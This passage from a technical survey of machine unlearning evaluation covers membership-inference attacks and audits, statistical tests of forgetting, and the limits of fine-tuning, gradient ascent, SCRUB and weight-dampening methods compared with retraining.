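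They define unlearning quality as 1 minus the advantage of the strongest attack, so retraining scores 1. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a score based on a raw attack gave less sensible results. This score was 1 minus the attack's AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random deleted record above a random unseen one. With one differentially private training procedure, the unlearning method SalUn scored 0.488 and retraining 0.479, as if SalUn had removed more of the deleted records' influence than retraining without them.

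Certified unlearning also bounds the advantage in this game. With δ = 0, the advantage is at most 2(1 − 2/(e^ε + 1)), which is about 0.10 for ε = 0.1 and 0.92 for ε = 1. Above ε ≈ 1.1, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the advantage.

Swapping corrects the zero point of the scale, but the rest of the scale still depends on the attacks. The original model, with no unlearning, scored 0.587, so even the strongest attack had an advantage of only 0.413 against it. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a method removed 90% of the traces. Each attack tested one record at a time, and an attack that combined several records might do better. The score is also an average, so a few exposed people barely change it unless the evaluator gives their records more weight.

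### When a failed attack looks like forgetting

Many attacks learn to separate members from non-members and are then applied to deleted records, which may resemble neither group. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that evaluators should not count a deleted record as forgotten just because such an attack classifies it as a non-member. Unlearning may have moved the record to a part of the network's feature space where the attack had no training examples and its classifications are unreliable.

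They support this with a bound on the attack's error. Along with the usual terms for training error and limited data, the bound includes a term √(½D), where D measures the mismatch between the records the attack trained on and the deleted records it must classify. When D is large, good results on the training records no longer guarantee good results on the deleted ones, but the attack may still be accurate, since an upper bound on error can be far above the true value. The objection is also weaker against U-LiRA, whose shadow models have unlearned the record in question. Sun and colleagues reply that attacks of this kind reduce the mismatch without removing it, and need tens of shadow models, each of which takes a lot of compute to train.

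Their alternative, statistical membership inference (SMI), judges the deleted records as a group. It models the distribution of their features, F_u, as a mixture of the distributions for members, F_m, and non-members, F_n:

F_u ≈ (1 − ρ)F_m + ρF_n

The proportion ρ is the estimated degree of forgetting. If a feature averages 10 for members, 4 for non-members and 5.5 for the deleted records, then ρ = (10 − 5.5)/(10 − 4) = 0.75. One version of SMI matches the variances and covariances of many features. The more accurate version, SMI-M, transforms the features with a kernel, a function that measures similarity between records, and then matches averages as in this example.

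SMI-M took 4.3 seconds on CIFAR-100 once the features were available, while training a single shadow model took about 41 minutes. For fully retrained networks, where the correct estimate is 100%, SMI-M estimated 90% to 94% in the main experiments. It estimated 62% to 78% for SCRUB, 55% to 69% for fine-tuning, and 33% to 45% for a method that adds scaled noise to the weights.

Because even retraining falls short of 100%, an evaluator without a retrained model cannot tell whether 90% means complete forgetting. Sun and colleagues also found that SMI needs at least 20 deleted records per class and is weaker than ordinary attacks on single records, so it suits large deletions better than one person's request. When they used adversarial examples to fake unlearning, the estimated proportion came out far above 10, an impossible value that at least shows something is wrong. SMI is also still partly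 open to the objection that motivated it, because it counts resemblance to non-members as success. A mixture of members and non-members may also be a poor description of records that resemble neither group after unlearning.

### Testing a group for dependence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, also judge groups of records without a retrained model, but they look for dependence among the network's responses. The training records all helped shape the same weights, so the network's responses to them should depend on one another more than its responses to unseen records do.

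The evaluator splits a group of deleted records into two random halves and collects the network's activations for each. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) then measures the dependence between the halves:

HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

K and L are tables of similarities between records within each half, n is the number of records in a half, H is a matrix that subtracts averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal. The evaluator shuffles one half 200 times to get a distribution of values, then repeats this for a group known to be in the retain set and a group the model never saw. If the distribution for the deleted records is closer to the unseen group's than to the retained group's, the evaluator counts the deleted records as forgotten.

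Zhang and colleagues deleted 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with several methods and tested 100 groups of 1,000 deleted images. They compared the results with a common membership attack:

| Method | Accuracy on forget set | Attack success rate | Groups judged forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 93.3% | 0.30 | 87% |
| Random labels | 98.6% | 0.29 | 84% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
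| Sparsity | 90.6% | 0.42 | 51% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 3% |

The attack could not distinguish Unroll from retraining, but the dependence test could. Using the activations of the layer before the output, the test classified 94% of groups as forgotten after retraining and 4% after Unroll. Its result for the sparsity method is less trustworthy, because the test often misclassified groups of known status on that model.

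Passing the test does not show that a model matches retraining. Training on random labels did almost as well on it as retraining, even though accuracy on the deleted images was more than five points too high. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not distinguish unlearning from general forgetting, for example when further training has damaged the model. What the test measures is also in some doubt. Statisticians normally shuffle one half to simulate independence, so some of the difference between groups may come from how widely their activations are spread.

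The test needs large groups and suitable reference records. On retrained models, its F1 score, which balances missed groups against false alarms, ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 with 400 records and from 0.73 to 1.00 with 2,000. The evaluator must also have kept some records known to be in the training data and some known not to be. The result can change with the choice of these records and the width of the similarity function.

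### From guesses to a lower bound on ε

A membership test can also check a claimed (ε, δ) guarantee. If an attacker guesses better than the guarantee allows, the guarantee is false. Sarmasarkar and colleagues use this to calculate lower bounds on ε.

In the audit's threat model, the attacker knows the training and unlearning algorithms, the initial weights and the order in which training shuffled the data. The attacker can run both algorithms repeatedly but can only query the model under test, without seeing its weights or any other random choices, such as the noise added during unlearning. This attacker is stronger than usual, but the guarantees of the certified methods in the audit still hold against it.

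The auditor divides a pool of records into batches. In each run, a random half of the batches go into the training data, and the unlearning method then deletes them. The rest are never used. The auditor queries the unlearned model and guesses which batches it trained on, and may abstain on the least certain ones. When there are two batches and one is used, a guarantee of ε with δ = 0 limits the chance of a correct guess to e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε)). If the auditor is right 90% of the time, ε must be at least ½ · log 9, or about 1.1, before allowing for sampling error. More batches make larger bounds possible. The published bounds hold with 95% confidence for δ = 0.

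Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested uncertified methods on CIFAR-100 and on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. For CIFAR-100, they deleted either random images or images from mostly different classes than the retain set. The lower bounds were:

| Method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, different classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
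| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Newton-style update with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

Bounds for uncertified methods often exceeded 50 to 60, but gradient ascent left almost no detectable trace on Shakespeare. Another method alternates training on the retain set with ascent on the forget set. On CIFAR-100 with different classes, its bound was zero when it alternated at every step and 66 when it took four retain steps for each ascent step. The Newton-style update has a proven guarantee for convex losses, and its bound of 142.5 shows how badly such a guarantee can fail when a deep network does not meet its assumptions.

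These numbers describe the whole forget set. For CIFAR-100, the auditor made 3,000 guesses about single images in each run. By Sarmasarkar and colleagues' formula, getting about two-thirds of them right is enough for a bound of around 80. That is serious leakage, but any one person's deleted image may still be hard to identify.

The certified methods had very small bounds. For Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning, the bound was about zero at every setting, even where the certificate allowed an ε of 100,000. A certificate that loose gives no meaningful guarantee, so either the method forgets far better than its proof shows or the audit misses traces. The audit used six batches of 750 images and 100 runs, so its formula could give a bound of at most about 3.2, even if every guess were right. The contrast with the uncertified methods is therefore smaller than the bounds suggest, although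 the auditor still did little better than chance on the certified ones. On simple convex problems, where the theory is more precise, the audited bounds came much closer to the certified ε.

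## Where prediction agreement and membership leakage come apart

Suppose the answers of unlearned and retrained models had the same joint distribution on every possible set of inputs. By the post-processing property, someone who could only query the model would then learn no more about the deleted records than a retrained model reveals. Golatkar and colleagues prove a version of this for models that match only approximately. Let Y be some fact about the forget set, such as whether it contains a particular photo, and let g(θ) be anything an attacker computes from a model with weights θ. Then

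I(Y; g(θᵤ)) ≤ E[KL(g(θᵤ) ‖ g(θᵣ))]

Here θᵤ are the unlearned weights and θᵣ are the weights of a reference model that never used the forget set. The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much the attacker can learn about Y from g. The right side is the KL divergence between the two distributions of g, averaged over possible forget sets. If the distributions match, g gives the attacker no information about Y.

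Evaluators can't check every set of inputs. They usually compare averages over a limited number of inputs, and often have only one unlearned and one retrained model. Each of these shortcuts can make them miss leakage. In the earlier example of U-LiRA, a photo's score followed N(2, 1) in models that had unlearned it and N(0, 1) in models that had never seen it. The photo could easily score 1 in both an unlearned and a retrained model, so the two would agree perfectly, although over many runs the attack detects the photo 37% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1%.

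### The same accuracy on different records

Two classifiers can have the same average accuracy but differ on individual photos. Suppose the company deletes 1,000 photos, and the unlearned and retrained classifiers each give the training label on 800 of them, so the accuracy gap is zero. Both give the training label on the same 760 photos, and neither does on another 160. Only the unlearned classifier gives it on 40 atypical photos, like the cat labelled "chair", and only the retrained one gives it on the remaining 40, which are ordinary.

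Comparing the predictions photo by photo is of limited help. If the classifiers make the same mistakes on the 160 photos, they agree on 92% of the forget set. Two retrained models agreed about as often on test images in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, so the control doesn't reveal the problem either.

An attacker can still identify the 40 atypical photos. Suppose a classifier that never trained on one of them would predict the photo's label in only 1% of runs. The attacker flags a photo when the company's classifier predicts its label but a classifier that never trained on it rarely would. This flags 40 of the 1,000 deleted photos (4%) and, on average, 0.4 of 1,000 unseen photos of the same kinds (0.04%). A deleted photo is a hundred times as likely to be flagged, but the attack's accuracy over both groups is only 52%.

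The errors on the 40 ordinary photos cancel the effect of the atypical photos on the accuracy figure, but not the leakage. An attacker learns nothing about membership from these errors if the unlearned classifier makes them equally often on unseen photos, but if it makes them mainly on deleted photos, the attacker has another way to find those photos.

### Four combinations

In this table, "agreement" means a match on the summary measures that evaluators usually report. The case in the second row could not occur if the full joint distributions matched.

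| Predictions compared with retraining | Membership leakage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | No more than from retraining | The ridge models from which Bhattacharjee and colleagues deleted records exactly |
| Agree on average | Yes | The classifier above, which still gives the labels of 40 atypical photos |
| Disagree | None detected | A classifier that has lost much of what it memorised about all its training photos, and treats deleted and unseen photos alike |
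| Disagree | Yes | A classifier that gives absurd answers, but only on deleted photos |

An evaluator who ran only a membership test would accept the classifier that has lost its memorised answers. That classifier protects the people who asked for deletion, but it may misclassify unusual photos that the company was entitled to keep and that a retrained classifier would still get right.

### Leakage from forgetting too much

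The absurd answers in the last row can come from pushing unlearning too far. Golatkar and colleagues warn that defining forgetting by a change in the loss can make a deleted record more noticeable. They call this the "Streisand effect", after Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photo of her house drew attention to it.

Of 100 classifiers trained without the company's ordinary cat photo, 98 call it a cat. Suppose the company's method always makes the classifier call it a dog, and causes similar errors on the other ordinary photos the company deletes. An attacker who flags an ordinary photo as deleted whenever the classifier gets it wrong then catches all the deleted ones and wrongly flags 2% of the unseen ones. About 98% of the flags are correct if half of the attacker's candidates are deleted photos, but only about a third are correct if one candidate in a hundred is. An unusually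 uncertain answer can also reveal a deleted photo, such as when a ten-class classifier gives every class a probability of 0.1 on a clear photo of a cat.

Hiding the probabilities does not prevent membership leakage, because a wrong label is enough to cause it. Attackers can also learn more from labels by altering the input. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects* (2024), Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that models that release only labels remain vulnerable. Their attack perturbs a record and compares how the original and unlearned models' labels change. It needs access to both models and a lot of computation.

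Common evaluations can reward excessive forgetting. One measure is the share of deleted records that a membership attack classifies as unseen, and evaluators often treat a higher share as better. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, deleted 100 images from a small five-class version of CIFAR-10. The attack classified 27% of them as unseen after retraining and 58% after a one-step Newton update. An attacker could use this difference, even though the measure favors the Newton update.

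A language model's refusal to answer can reveal that a text was deleted. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) lists standard refusals and extreme rises in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model, as strong signs that the text was in the forget set. Auditors therefore face a conflict, because a change large enough to prove deletion can also reveal membership to users who see it.

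*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses such changes to discover which questions a model was made to forget. If a model answers questions about every researcher in a department except one, an attacker can guess whose data the developer deleted. Varying the wording of the refusals is unlikely to prevent this, because the attack combines evidence from wording and meaning over repeated queries. The attacker needs a list of candidate names and questions, which is harder to build if nothing similar occurs in the retain set. The attack is also more reliable at ranking the people most likely to have been forgotten than at estimating how many there are.

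### Separate games for leakage and closeness

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage and closeness to retraining separately. Its framework, RULI, has two games. In both, the attacker chooses a set of target records, the challenger trains on some of them and then unlearns them, and the attacker receives a model's output on one target.

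- **Leakage game.** The output always comes from the unlearned model. The attacker guesses whether the model unlearned the target or never trained on it.
- **Closeness game.** If the target was deleted, the output comes from the unlearned model. If it was never used, the output comes from a model that trained without it and has not undergone unlearning. The attacker guesses which model produced the output.

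Only the leakage game represents a realistic attack. The closeness game is for the company's own evaluator, who can train both kinds of model.

For each target, RULI uses shadow models to estimate three distributions of the model's score: p_D after the target's deletion, p_N in models that never saw the target but unlearned other records, and p_R in models that never saw it and unlearned nothing. The attacker then computes

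Λ = p_D(s) / p_N(s) for leakage, and Ψ = p_D(s) / p_R(s) for closeness

where s is the observed score. RULI fits smooth curves to the scores, so it does not have to assume that they are normally distributed.

Suppose retrained models' scores for a photo follow N(4, 1), and unlearning lowers every photo's score by 2, so the scores for deleted and unseen photos both follow N(2, 1). The leakage test can do no better than guessing, while the closeness test is right 84% of the time.

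Naderloui and colleagues criticise U-LiRA for comparing the scores of deleted records with those from retrained models, which mixes prediction agreement with membership leakage. This objection does not seem to apply to Hayes and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment, where the models that had never been trained on a given image had also unlearned other images.

#### Choosing vulnerable records

Most records in a random forget set are hard to identify even before deletion, so they say little about how well a method protects the others. Naderloui and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary membership attack on CIFAR models first. They called records that the attack identified easily "vulnerable" and those it could not identify "protected". They then trained 90 shadow models for each choice of forget set and measured leakage after four unlearning methods. The table gives the true-positive rates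 at a false-positive rate of 1% on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Random records | Vulnerable records only | Vulnerable records deleted with protected ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 1% | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 5% | 8.5% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 7% | 6% | 22.8% |
| Ascent and retain-set training together | 4% | 21% | 18.5% |

For three of the methods, vulnerable records leaked most when the forget set also contained protected ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging gradients over a mixed batch leaves too small an update for the vulnerable records, but they did not test this explanation.

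When the forget set mixed vulnerable records with others, SCRUB and gradient ascent had nearly the same accuracy gap to retraining on that set (7.5 and 7.75 percentage points), but the membership inference attack's true-positive rate was more than twice as high for gradient ascent. On the vulnerable records, the rate for gradient ascent was at least 20% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

These figures come from single runs. In a related test with 250 deleted and 250 unseen vulnerable records, a false-positive rate of 1% meant that only two or three unseen records were misclassified, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. The gap between RULI and simpler attacks was much larger. In that test, RULI's true-positive rate was on average about 12 times that of a population attack on CIFAR-10 and nine times on CIFAR-100, even though both attacks targeted the same vulnerable records.

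#### A model that resists the attack but differs from retraining

Over ten runs with the mixed forget set, SCRUB did worse on average than the sparsity method in the leakage game but better in the closeness game. In the leakage game, the attacker's true-positive rate was 11.8% against SCRUB and 1.4% against the sparsity method. The latter was barely above the false-positive rate of 1%, so the attacker could hardly tell which records the sparsity method had deleted. In the closeness game, the true-positive rate was 8.8% against SCRUB and 23.3% against the sparsity method, and the attacker could tell the sparsity method's outputs from those of retrained models 81% of the time.

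The sparsity method also made the model less accurate on records that nobody had asked to delete. On vulnerable records in the retain set, the retrained model was right 96% of the time and the sparsity method's model only 45%. Most of this loss was not visible in accuracy on the whole retain set, which was 99.8% for the retrained model and 94.8% for the sparsity method's. Naderloui and colleagues suggest that the loss came from removing about 60% of the weights. However, removing only 7% instead changed accuracy on the vulnerable records by just one or two percentage points, which counts against that explanation.

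In the same experiment, the choice of records affected the true-positive rate more than the choice of test. For SCRUB, Naderloui and colleagues' implementation of U-LiRA had a true-positive rate of 1.1% on random records from one class and 8.6% on vulnerable records. Switching to RULI's test raised the rate to 11.8%. RULI also needed less computation. For 1,200 targets, it used about 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model, compared with 270 times for U-LiRA.

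#### Transformers and text

The pattern also appeared in a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. When SCRUB deleted vulnerable images mixed with others, RULI's true-positive rate was 10.9% and the population attack's was 1.0%.

To test RULI on text, Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2 small, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They made the models memorise sequences of seven tokens and then unlearn some of them. After unlearning by gradient ascent, RULI identified up to 54% of the deleted sequences at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the closeness game, its accuracy reached 90% for Pythia-70m. Training enough shadow models to repeat this test on a large commercial language model may be impractical. An outside attacker would also need to know how the developer trained the model and unlearned the data.

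### Noisy copies of deleted records

Both of RULI's games use the exact records that the company deleted. Hsu and colleagues also test slightly altered copies, because an unlearned model might still recognise these when a retrained model does not. They define the residual knowledge of a deleted record with input x and label y as

r_τ(x, y) = Pr[f_U(x′) = y] / Pr[f_R(x′) = y]

where f_U and f_R are one unlearned and one retrained model, and x′ is a random copy of x within distance τ. They estimate both probabilities from 100 copies. If the unlearned classifier calls 30 noisy copies of the mislabelled photo "chair" and the retrained one calls only three of them that, the ratio is 10. A ratio of 1 does not show that the models agree, since they could recognise equally many copies but different ones.

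On CIFAR-10, Hsu and colleagues deleted 2,000 images, half of the training images in one class, then fine-tuned the original model on the retain set, adding noise to each update. With pixel noise of 0.019, on a scale of 0 to 1, 9.3% of the deleted images had a ratio above 1. At 0.031, about 7% did. On the small five-class data set, a method based on a linear approximation of the network left 48% of the 100 deleted images with a ratio above 1 at that noise level.

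With no noise, both shares were 0%, even though the two models disagreed on 18.4% of the deleted images on CIFAR-10. All 100 copies are identical without noise, so the ratio can only be 0, 1 or undefined.

A second retrained model would have been a useful control. Suppose each retrained model is equally likely to recognise half or all of the noisy copies of a photo. The possible ratios between two such models are 1, 1, 2 and 0.5, which average 1.125. Exact retraining can therefore give an average ratio above 1, and ratios above 1 for some records, without any trace of the forget set. The published percentages do not show how much of the effect exceeds this variation.

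Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement near a record is unavoidable in high dimensions, even between models that meet the (ε, δ) standard. However, the probability they guarantee is at most 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), or only about 0.003% for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and the proof assumes that the two models disagree on at least half of the input space. The result concerns disagreement between individual models, which a certificate on the weights does not rule out, so it does not weaken the certificate. By the post-processing property, the certificate also covers answers to noisy copies.

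#### A remedy that can forget too much

To reduce residual knowledge, Hsu and colleagues fine-tune the original model with a method called RURK. It minimises

average loss on the retain set − λ · average loss on noisy copies of deleted records

The minus sign means that training raises the loss on the copies, and λ controls how strongly. In principle, the method searches for copies that the model still recognises, but it can use random copies to save time.

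On CIFAR-10, RURK's average gap to the retrained model, over three accuracies and a membership attack, was 2.65 percentage points. SCRUB's was 4.84, and a method that combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set came almost as close as RURK, at 2.71. RURK kept the ratio near 1 for very small amounts of noise and pushed it below 1 for larger ones. The error rates on noisy copies of the deleted images show what happened:

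| Noise | Original | Retrained | Fine-tuning with noisy updates | RURK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.2% | 13.6% | 11.1% |
| 0.0125 | 0.6% | 14.8% | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| 0.0314 | 16.6% | 26.7% | 90.9% | 61.9% |

At the highest noise level, RURK's error rate was more than twice the retrained model's. Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable, because the model no longer recognises the noisy copies. But if the model makes these errors mainly on copies of deleted images, the errors reveal membership, just as other excessive forgetting does. Comparing the error rate with that on noisy copies of unseen images of the same class would show whether this happens.

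Some owners alter their images slightly before publishing them so that models learn little from them. *SoK* tests what happens when a developer deletes these protected images from a model. In some cases, the model's accuracy suggested that it had forgotten the clean versions, but membership attacks on them became more successful. Fine-tuning and an update based on estimated influence were especially prone to this.

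### Deletions that tests cannot see

When a membership test finds no trace of a record, the deletion may have worked or the test may be too weak. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, separated these explanations by testing deletions they knew were real. They trained 502 image classifiers on two data sets, one of pets and one of aircraft, including models retrained with one target photo left out. If an evaluator cannot distinguish such a model from models trained with the photo, the reason cannot be that the deletion failed.

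Many of these deletions went undetected in the predictions. Luo and colleagues then looked at the 512 activations just before the output layer. The pet classifier has 37 breeds, so only 36 independent directions among these activations affect the predicted probabilities. A photo can therefore change the activations along the other directions without changing any prediction.

For each pet photo, the evaluator used 24 models that had trained on it to establish the normal range of activations, 25 more to set the detection threshold and another 50 to measure false alarms. For 7.8% of the target photos, the evaluator detected the deletion only by also examining directions that do not affect predictions. One of these photos showed an English cocker spaniel. Its deletion became detectable with 256 directions, with two false alarms among the 50 models, but with 384 or more directions, false alarms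 for this photo exceeded the 5% limit. The deletion of an American bulldog photo went undetected at every number of directions tested.

Some of the 7.8% may be false alarms. Luo and colleagues had only one model trained without each target, allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, and tried ten numbers of directions, so a few detections would be likely by chance. Repeated retraining without the same photos would show which ones were real.

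A simpler experiment gives clearer evidence that a test can discard information present in a model's outputs. Luo and colleagues trained a small network to generate colour-shape pairs from 16 colours and 16 shapes, with each of the 256 pairs appearing once in the training data. They retrained it without each pair in turn and drew 1,020 outputs from each model. Evaluators that counted colours and shapes separately could not reliably identify any of the deletions, while evaluators that counted pairs in the same outputs identified all 256. A network retrained without "red circle" still generates red triangles and blue circles, so the totals for red and for circles barely change, but the count for red circles falls to almost zero.

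Luo and colleagues prove a related limit. Suppose an evaluator has a linear score for each of n possible deletions, all calculated from the same d features. If each score must respond to every wrong deletion at most ρ times as strongly as to the right one, then

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

For 256 deletions and ρ = 0.1, the evaluator needs at least 73 independent features. The separate colour and shape counts provide only 30, so some wrong deletion must produce a response at least 17% as strong as the right one. In the experiment, the strongest wrong response was on average 77.5% as strong as the right one with separate counts and 0.4% as strong with pair counts.

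A membership test that finds nothing is stronger evidence of deletion the more often it would detect a remaining trace. Suppose a trace and a clean deletion are equally likely beforehand, and the test detects 37% of traces at a false-positive rate of 1%. If it finds nothing, the probability of a clean deletion rises from 50% to 61%. If it detects only 1.7% of traces, as for the less exposed photo in the U-LiRA example, the probability rises to just 50.2%. Evaluators can check for this weakness by running a suitably calibrated version of the test on the original model, which was certainly trained on the record. If the test cannot detect the record there, finding nothing after unlearning is almost no evidence that the record's influence is gone.

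## Why approximate methods fall short of retraining

Most approximate methods start from the original trained model and change its weights. A deleted record influenced every training step after it was first used, so a method that corrects only the final weights has to estimate how those later steps would have gone without that record.

### Two steps of gradient descent

A model with a single weight w, which it predicts for every input, shows the problem. Its loss on a record with true value y is ½(w − y)², so the gradient is w − y. Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The first step uses the record to be deleted, which has y = 10, and the second uses a retained record with y = 2.

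| | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0 − 0.1 · (0 − 10) = 1 | 1 − 0.1 · (1 − 2) = 1.1 |
| Retraining | 0 (no step) | 0 − 0.1 · (0 − 2) = 0.2 |
| One-step correction | | 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 |

The correction subtracts the 1 that the deleted record added, which leaves the weight at 0.1, but retraining gives 0.2. In the original run, the weight was already closer to 2 when the second step began, so the retained record added only 0.1 instead of the 0.2 it adds in retraining.

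The error can grow with more training. Each further step on the retained record shrinks the gap between the original and retrained weights by 10%. After ten such steps instead of one, the gap is only 0.35, but the correction still subtracts 1. It therefore overshoots by 0.65, which is a larger error than leaving the model unchanged. If the loss curved downwards, as it can in a neural network, the gap would grow by 10% per step and reach 2.6, and the correction would remove less than half of it.

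Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, work out the general case. For two steps,

w₂ ≈ w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²h₂g₁

where g₁ and g₂ are the two records' gradients at the initial weight w₀, and h₂ is the curvature of the second record's loss. Adding back ηg₁ removes the deleted record from the first bracket but not from the last term, which in the example is 0.01 · 1 · (−10) = −0.1, exactly the error in the table.

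Over t steps, these cross terms multiply. With one record per batch, computing the ones that involve the deleted record takes at least as much computation as training. Thudi and colleagues therefore correct only the first-order part and estimate the size of the rest as

e = η² · σ · ‖w_t − w₀‖ · (t − 1)/2

where σ is the average over the training steps of the largest curvature. The estimate grows with the length of training and with the distance the weights have moved. A training penalty that keeps the weights closer to their starting point makes later deletions more accurate, but the developer has to use it from the beginning.

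### Fine-tuning on the retain set

The simplest method continues ordinary training without the deleted records:

θ ← θ − η∇L_R(θ)

Here L_R is the average loss on the retain set. The method never uses the forget set, so it relies on further training to overwrite whatever the model learned from it. If the original model already fits the retain set, the gradient of L_R is close to zero, so further training overwrites little.

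Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, prove that fine-tuning on the retained records leaves the model unchanged in linear regression with more features than records. Suppose the only retained record has the first feature and a target value of 2, and the deleted one has the second feature and a target value of 3. Training on both gives the weights (2, 3). Fine-tuning moves to the nearest weights that fit the retained record, so it stays at (2, 3), which already fits. Retraining from zero gives (2, 0). The loss on the deleted record is 0 after fine-tuning and 9 after retraining. The result also holds when the retained and deleted records share some features.

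Deep networks rarely fit their data this exactly, so fine-tuning changes them, but often not enough to match retraining. When Ding and colleagues deleted a class from CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned network misclassified only 8.4% of that class's training images, while the retrained network misclassified 100%.

Fine-tuning is well justified when the loss is strongly convex, because the loss then has a single lowest point that descent reaches from any start. For this case, Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, prove a certified guarantee when the developer also adds noise. They note that nearly all unlearning papers use fine-tuning as a baseline for deep networks, where it has no such guarantee and can stall at a point where the gradient vanishes. In their experiments, rewinding to an earlier checkpoint, which undoes part of the training, worked better.

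*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) analyses when gradient-based updates can leave the loss minimum where training ended, and counts unlearning as failed if they cannot. The updates must leave that minimum to reach a retrained model that lies elsewhere, but they can leave it without moving towards the retrained model.

### Gradient ascent on the forget set

Gradient ascent reverses the training step on the deleted records:

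θ ← θ + η∇L_F(θ)

where L_F is the average loss on the forget set. It needs no other data, which makes it attractive for language models with enormous training sets. Many versions alternate it with descent on the retain set to limit the damage.

The method has no natural stopping point, and its aim is wrong for a random forget set. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) shows that the probability of a retrained model's accuracy on a random forget set F differing from its accuracy on new data by a or more is at most 2 · exp(−2|F|a²). For 1,000 deleted photos, the probability of a difference of five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. A method that pushes accuracy on the forget set far below test accuracy is therefore almost certainly moving the model away from what retraining would produce.

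Ascent can also move a weight in the wrong direction from the first step. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues derive exact solutions for a simplified logistic regression in which each feature has its own weight. Suppose a feature that always indicates the correct label occurs in 90 of 900 retained records and 5 of 100 deleted ones. After the deletion, it is present in 10% of the data instead of 9.5%, so its weight should rise slightly. With a penalty of 0.1 on large weights, their formulas give:

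| Model | Weight |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.549 |
| Retrained | 0.567 |
| Descent and ascent combined | 0.352 |

The combined method lowers the feature's weight because the feature appears in the forget set. Each step moves the weight further from its retrained value, so stopping early cannot help.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used KLoM to compare 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained models for each setting on CIFAR-10. Most runs either barely changed the model or badly damaged it. Some runs appeared to forget ten random images without damaging the model, but choosing the right learning rate and stopping time required the retrained models' predictions. For the most influential images, no setting showed any sign of unlearning.

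### SCRUB's teacher and student

SCRUB, which Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, tries to control ascent by using the original model as a "teacher". A "student" starts as an exact copy of it. For each record x, d(x) is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's class probabilities. Training minimises

α · average d on the retain set + γ · average loss on the retain set − average d on the forget set

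where α and γ are adjustable constants. The student should stay close to the teacher on retained records and move away from it on deleted ones. Because these aims conflict, SCRUB alternates between a pass over the forget set and a pass over the retain set, and finishes with extra passes over the retain set.

The teacher learned from the deleted records and can pass their influence to the student through the retained ones. Suppose a deleted photo of a rare cat raised the original classifier's probability of "cat" for a similar retained photo from 0.80 to 0.95. A retrained classifier would give 0.80, but SCRUB's first term pulls the student towards 0.95. The last term can also pull the student away from the retrained classifier's answer, because it rewards any difference from the teacher, even on an ordinary photo for which the teacher and a retrained classifier would agree.

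Kurmanji and colleagues designed SCRUB to produce a high error on the forget set, which suits the removal of wrong labels. For privacy, they add a rewinding step because an unusually high error can identify deleted records:

1. Save the student after every pass.
2. At the end, measure its error on unseen records that resemble the forget set.
3. Return to the saved student whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

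This sets a sensible target without retraining, but only for the average error and not for each record.

### Damping selected weights

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) tries to find the weights that matter mainly to the deleted records and shrink them. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, measure the importance of weight i for a data set by the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. This is an entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. If Fᵢ is the weight's importance for the forget set and Dᵢ its importance for all the training data, the rule is

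θᵢ ← min(λDᵢ/Fᵢ, 1) · θᵢ  if Fᵢ > αDᵢ

and all other weights stay as they are. The constants α and λ control how many weights shrink and by how much. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight 25 times as important for the forget set as for the full data shrinks from 2 to 0.08, while one that is five times as important does not change.

SSD needs the full training data only once, to calculate the Dᵢ, after which the company can discard them. It is fast because it involves no further training. But the deleted record may have moved every weight in the network, including those below the threshold. Foster and colleagues accept this because they expect such weights to hold general knowledge, such as how to recognise a person in a photo, rather than who the person is. That may be a reasonable view of privacy, but retraining would remove the record's contribution to general knowledge too. There is also no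 reason why retraining should bring the selected weights close to zero, and scoring each weight separately ignores how weights work together.

### Influence and Newton updates

Influence methods try to calculate where retraining would end. Let ρ be the share of the data to be deleted. If training reached a minimum of the average loss, the gradients balance there:

(1 − ρ)∇L_R(θ) + ρ∇L_F(θ) = 0

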